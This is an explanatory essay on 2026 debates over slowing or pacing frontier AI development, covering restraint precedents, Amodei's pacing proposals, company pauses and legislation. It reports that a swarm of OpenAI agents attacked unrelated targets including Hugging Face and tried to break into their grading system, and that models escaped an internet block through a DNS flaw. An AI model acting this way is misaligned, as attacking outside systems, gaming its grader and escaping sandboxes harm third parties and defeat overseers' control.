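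Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They are withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop customers from using their models to develop similar attacks. The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

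VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause work on AI-powered cryptography, partly for fear that China might steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. A day later, a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. One source said Anthropic paused in October. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to demand a first look at important results, though Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules.

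Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wants researchers to keep looking for dangerous findings but to disclose them carefully. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that enemies will make the same discoveries anyway. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard among cryptographers. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her with approval in their statement, which doesn't mention a pause.

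Her argument is strongest for the new standards, because governments and companies are about to spend years moving everything to them, and a flaw would be much easier to fix before they finish. It is weaker for the old systems, because people already know they have to stop using them, and another attack might mainly help whoever stole it.

Secrecy has delayed the spread of cryptographic knowledge and left some systems vulnerable. In 1974, IBM researchers found a powerful way of attacking ciphers. They designed the American government's encryption standard to resist it and, after talking to the NSA, kept it secret. Academics published the same method about sixteen years later. In the meantime, Japanese engineers had designed a cipher called FEAL that was vulnerable to it. American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s also did lasting damage. They led software makers to build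 in a weak mode for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use it.

Sixteen years is probably far too hopeful now. One of Reuters's sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the American companies made their discoveries by October 2026, a Chinese laboratory three months behind would make them by January 2027, well before Anthropic and OpenAI finish changing their systems. The delay for a particular discovery could be much longer or shorter than the general lag in ability. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research.

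The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, which puts it in an awkward position. An agency that sees every weakness first can warn the public or keep the weakness for its own use. In this case the NSA warned people to change their systems, and VandeHei says it did so sooner than even the companies expected.

### The disaster nobody sees

Suppose that a line of research has a 2 percent chance of ending in disaster and that restrictions would halve that chance. There will almost certainly be no disaster either way, so a single case can't show whether restrictions worked. By a standard statistical calculation, it would take about 2,300 restricted cases and as many unrestricted ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference. There have been perhaps a few dozen cases. This is why admirers of Asilomar can say that the precautions worked while critics say there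 was never anything to prevent.

A reasonable precaution can be worth taking even if the feared harm never occurs, and the moratorium lasted only seven months, so the fact that the experiments turned out to be safe doesn't prove it was a mistake. It is better to judge a restriction by whether people had good reason to worry at the time and whether they relaxed the rules when the evidence changed. Asilomar did well by that test, but the restrictions on Golden Rice did badly because they lasted long after the evidence had become reassuring.

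The harm from restrictions is easier to estimate but just as hard to observe. The estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened if Indian farmers had planted Golden Rice in 2002 or reactor construction had kept accelerating, and small changes to those assumptions altered the estimated death tolls by a factor of two or more.

These cases aren't a random sample. Historians write about dramatic restraint and bitter disputes, but a scientist who quietly drops a bad idea leaves no record. Researchers also give things up more readily when they don't want them much. Mirror bacteria wouldn't be profitable in the near future, so the success so far of the appeal not to make them is weak evidence that restraint would work for a technology that companies and armies badly want.

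An accelerationist who compares a pause with a century of lower growth must first show that a temporary stop can slow progress permanently, and these cases offer some evidence on that. Genetic engineering boomed soon after 1975 with no sign of lasting damage from the moratorium, since researchers mostly wait when they expect to be back within a year. Nuclear power is the accelerationist's best example, because an industry loses its skills when it has no customers for twenty years. When American utilities stopped ordering reactors, experienced builders retired or found other work, and the few companies that tried again decades later had to relearn much of the trade at great expense.

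### When restraint has held

Restraint is easier when only a few groups can do the work. Few laboratories could carry out the experiments that worried Berg in 1974, and most of their leaders knew one another. If each group has a 99 percent chance of honouring an agreement, there is about a 90 percent chance that ten groups will all keep it, but only a 37 percent chance that a hundred will. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui demonstrated the problem in 2018, when he announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Prominent scientists had called for restraint three years earlier, in a process that *Trust in Science* compares to Asilomar. A Chinese court sent him to prison after the twins were born.

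He had hidden the work from most of his colleagues, so the success of a restriction also depends on how easily others can see violations. Academic biologists build their careers on publishing, which made it hard to gain from breaking the 1974 moratorium in secret. The Soviet weapons programme did not need to publish. Code-breaking with AI is close to the worst case for enforcement, because it leaves no trace outside the computers that run it.

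Withholding research can also reveal that it is important. Time's *Doomsday*, an account of the recombinant DNA debate, reports that a few physicists asked colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing atomic research so that Germany wouldn't benefit. French physicists published anyway, but by 1940 the Americans were withholding their papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. If several AI companies stop publishing on one branch of mathematics in the same month, foreign intelligence agencies can draw a similar conclusion.

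Restrictions are easier to keep when there are good substitutes. Diabetics had animal insulin, refrigerator makers had replacements for CFCs, and the internet has post-quantum cryptography, although changing over will take years. But people choose substitutes more for price and convenience than for safety. Germany closed its nuclear reactors to protect people, but partly replaced them with coal, which killed about a thousand people a year. Governments should therefore find out what people will use instead before restricting anything.

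Agreement among researchers matters most when restraint is voluntary. The recombinant DNA moratorium held without a law to enforce it, and so far the appeal against mirror bacteria has too. Gain-of-function researchers never agreed even on the rough size of the danger, and American policy has gone from a pause to a light review to a broad ban within twelve years. Scientists' agreement matters much less where opponents can use courts and permits. More than a hundred Nobel laureates signed a letter in 2016 asking Greenpeace to stop opposing Golden Rice, but in 2024 a Philippine court ordered farmers to stop growing it.

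## How the disagreement shapes the pace of AI development

In 1974, biologists who worked with recombinant DNA asked for a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. By late 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were also asking for limits on their own work. None of them had stopped when outsiders asked them to in 2023, and the delays they have accepted since then total only weeks.

### Two calls to stop

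In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading company stopped. Elon Musk, who also signed, announced his new AI company that July.

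In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They wanted the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported building it. Unlike the six-month pause, the prohibition would have no set end date, so it could last for decades or indefinitely.

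### Accelerationists in Washington

At first, accelerationists influenced American policy far more than these signatories did. Andreessen and his business partner endorsed Trump in July 2024. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. A few weeks later, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict AI rules.

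The accelerationists didn't get everything they wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year block on state AI laws. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* treats their support for Trump as a spectacular mistake. ("Decel" is their slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.)

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare,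 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Two days before the withdrawal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the executive order to go further. He proposed mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios expected critics to accuse him of using strict rules to protect Anthropic's lead. The forced withdrawal was an awkward example of the power he wanted the government to have. He has since said that the government should block models only through a well-defined process, so that decisions aren't arbitrary or secretive.

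None of these measures limited how quickly a company could develop its next model internally. Amodei took up that question in September.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense to him because he couldn't see what developers would have done with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom's timing model often favours a late pause for the same reason.

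This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about the other things Amodei now wants. Training outside evaluators, writing laws and negotiating with China can take years, and governments could have started on all of them in 2023 without a dangerous model to study.

One reason Amodei changed his mind was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI systems to help build more capable ones. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with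 a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

Later evidence supports his claim about speed. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

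How alarming this is depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If research stays twice as fast, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate. If instead each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before, starting with six months, then three months, then six weeks, any number of them would fit into twelve months. In practice something would interrupt this sequence, since researchers also need computing power and time to run experiments. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no such explosion is imminent. Lambert (2026) writes in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that he expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering work within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

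These doubts leave Amodei's other reason untouched, because OpenAI's agents attacked those targets without any intelligence explosion.

Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models. He proposes pacing, which means improving AI's capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and he describes three steps:

1. Every frontier company, meaning one that develops the most capable models, gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
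2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where such agreements would be legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. According to Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

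### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that the company had announced a two-week halt to some of its training on 18 August. OpenAI tightened the security of its tests after the Hugging Face attack, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the improvements weren't enough. In September, experimental models got around a block on internet access by exploiting a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI suspended training of its most advanced models for eleven days and resumed on 1 October with the internet blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

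These pauses are evidence that a company can stop expensive work to fix a specific fault, but much weaker evidence that companies would stop for a danger nobody has seen yet. OpenAI alone decided when to start and end the pauses, and it was unlikely to lose much ground to competitors during an eleven-day halt.

### Five principles and a 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law covering frontier AI companies:

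1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or organisations it licenses, must test frontier models, and the government can block both their release and their internal training or use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.
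5. Companies can't train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt this. But he points out that developers have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, so a law has to draw a line somewhere between routine help and full automation.

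Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of some of these rules as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. It has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei says no incident prompted this delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved to safety and security work, and that the company is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse.

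Anthropic says that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. These fixes are useful, but they mainly make the models harder to steal. They are little evidence of whether the models are safer to use, and readers can't tell from the total how many of the problems were serious.

The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman, who had helped to fund the campaign against strict rules a year earlier. The statement combines a commitment to keep building smarter AI with a call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls this an elaborate way of saying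 that there are no limits. His suspicion is reasonable, because changing limits restrain a company only if somebody else decides when they change.

### How much time would this buy?

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the group whose judgments Gan used to model speed limits, has estimated how long these waits would delay AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, assumes that developers apply the waiting period to every improvement in their models. His median estimates are:

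| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining causes a delay of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime. All of these figures are highly uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the longer wait would gain less than half of the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Most of the remaining time would have to come from the capability thresholds in his fifth principle.

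Lifland has doubts about those thresholds and would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power, but experts would dispute whether safety has improved enough to match a model's capabilities. But caps could backfire, as in Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing.

Olle Häggström, who criticised Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence, thinks Anthropic's offer is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI would pass beyond human control after six more generations of models. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

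The same calculation with a 90-day wait gives 540 days, or about eighteen months. This is much longer than Lifland's estimate, partly because Häggström generously assumes that no progress happens during the waits, although researchers could continue working with the previous model.

Häggström thinks AI companies should stop and raise awareness of the danger, whether or not their competitors do the same. Buterin and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz have defended this strategy against another blogger, Scott Alexander. Stopping would not gain much time by itself. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops for good, another company will reach the same capabilities about three months later. The strategy therefore depends on persuading other companies or governments to act. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

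### Four positions and their premises

Most people in this dispute hold some version of one of these positions:

| Position | Who holds it | Main reason | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue at full speed | Andreessen | Delay costs lives and wealth | The risk is small, or slowing down wouldn't reduce it |
| Pace | Amodei, OpenAI | Safety work needs time, but the benefits are large and rivals won't stop | A modest delay is enough, and companies use it well |
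| Pause by treaty | Lifland | Learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years | The United States and China can reach and enforce an agreement |
| Ban | Signatories of the 2025 statement | Nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe, and the public hasn't agreed to it | Governments can define superintelligence and detect attempts to build it |

AI company employees called in an open letter for the ability to pace automated AI research. In an article on Noahpinion, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, identified three implicit claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building an option to slow down is a good way to address them. Opponents of slowing need to refute only one of these claims. Naam disputes how near the danger is. Someone could also accept the danger but reject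 the remedy, for instance because too many people whom AI could save would die in the meantime. Amodei feels the force of this argument personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

In June 2025, Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that people who want to develop it safely should do so in the open, as in medical research. Open development would let more people find faults, but also copy dangerous models, which nobody can recall once others have downloaded them.

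AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several older objections to slowing down. Some say it is futile because people will die a few years later anyway, or that persuading enough people to cooperate is absurdly ambitious. Another objection is that safety work may go best just before dangerous systems arrive, so it might be better to approach them quickly. This was close to Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause in 2023, but if he is right that those systems are now less than a year away, it has become a reason to slow down.

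Some people who dislike pauses in AI development accept pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder, whereas pacing lets people speed up when they are comfortable with security and slow down when institutions can't cope. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. He expects policymakers to try it anyway, and to adopt a bad version unless someone has worked out a better one.

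Even an accelerationist could want a slower pace. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying to AI: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if a bad accident would lead governments to shut development down. If full speed carried a 30 percent chance of an accident that caused a ten-year halt, the average delay would be three years. If spending one extra year on safety cut that chance to 10 percent, the average delay would be two years, including the extra year. Someone who wanted superintelligence as early as possible should then prefer the slower pace. Nuclear power is a partial precedent, since several countries turned against it after accidents.

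### The length of the American lead

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland also worries about China, but he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. He then wants it to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race ahead regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

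Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If six months of extra safety work were enough, these companies could slow down alone and still be ahead. If the work takes many years, as Lifland believes, they can't, and the choice is between an agreement with China and building something unsafe.

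Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but this is longer than the lead he describes, so slowing down by that much would probably require China to slow down too. He wants both talks with China and tighter controls on chip exports to lengthen the lead. These could conflict, since the Chinese government may be less willing to cooperate on safety with a country that is restricting its access to chips. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help both governments respond to an accident but wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

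Suspicion of American motives could also hinder a slowdown. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, discusses a June report in which Anthropic warned that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years. The paper says that Anthropic asked the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, and notes that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion only days earlier.

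### Who should set the pace

Companies that sincerely support a slowdown can also benefit from it. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) suggests that pacing would give the leading laboratories time to deal with imbalances created by their models' rapid improvement. A leading company may also prefer rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its delays. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise does not suggest that investors expected the delays to be costly.

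Opponents of slowing AI development have interests too. Huang's company sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer if they slowed down, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Häggström and the AI Futures Project don't sell AI, although a forecasting group may find it hard to abandon a forecast that made it well known.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei published his September essay, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them if they got in its way.

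Karpf is especially sceptical about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply to join the company. If they were paid the same, the money would probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

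Amodei's November proposals answer part of this criticism. He now wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company and to let the government block dangerous models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that companies that comply with the new rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But Amodei's principles don't settle who would pay the evaluators. METR has shown that an outside group can publish an alarming finding about Anthropic, although investors are unlikely to be deterred by news that a company's models are improving twice as fast.

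Amodei also reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedding evaluators. This is a notable change from dismissing his first essay as a hoax. Evaluators would still need legal powers to force a company to act on their findings.

### What Congress could do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover systems people already use. A narrower definition of superintelligence would spare useful products, but it would also let companies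 come very close to superintelligence before the law applied.

In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded the same ban. Amodei agrees with them about the extreme case, in which AI builds its successors without people understanding how, but for anything less he would make companies wait rather than forbid the work. A ban would be simpler to state, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether it covered a programmer who asks an AI system to fix a bug in training software.

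Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees. A company that wanted to avoid strict rules would prefer a federal law that overrode state laws. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

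Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh notes in a later newsletter. They could pass a bill on AI development in the House without Republican votes, but they would probably need some in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto it.
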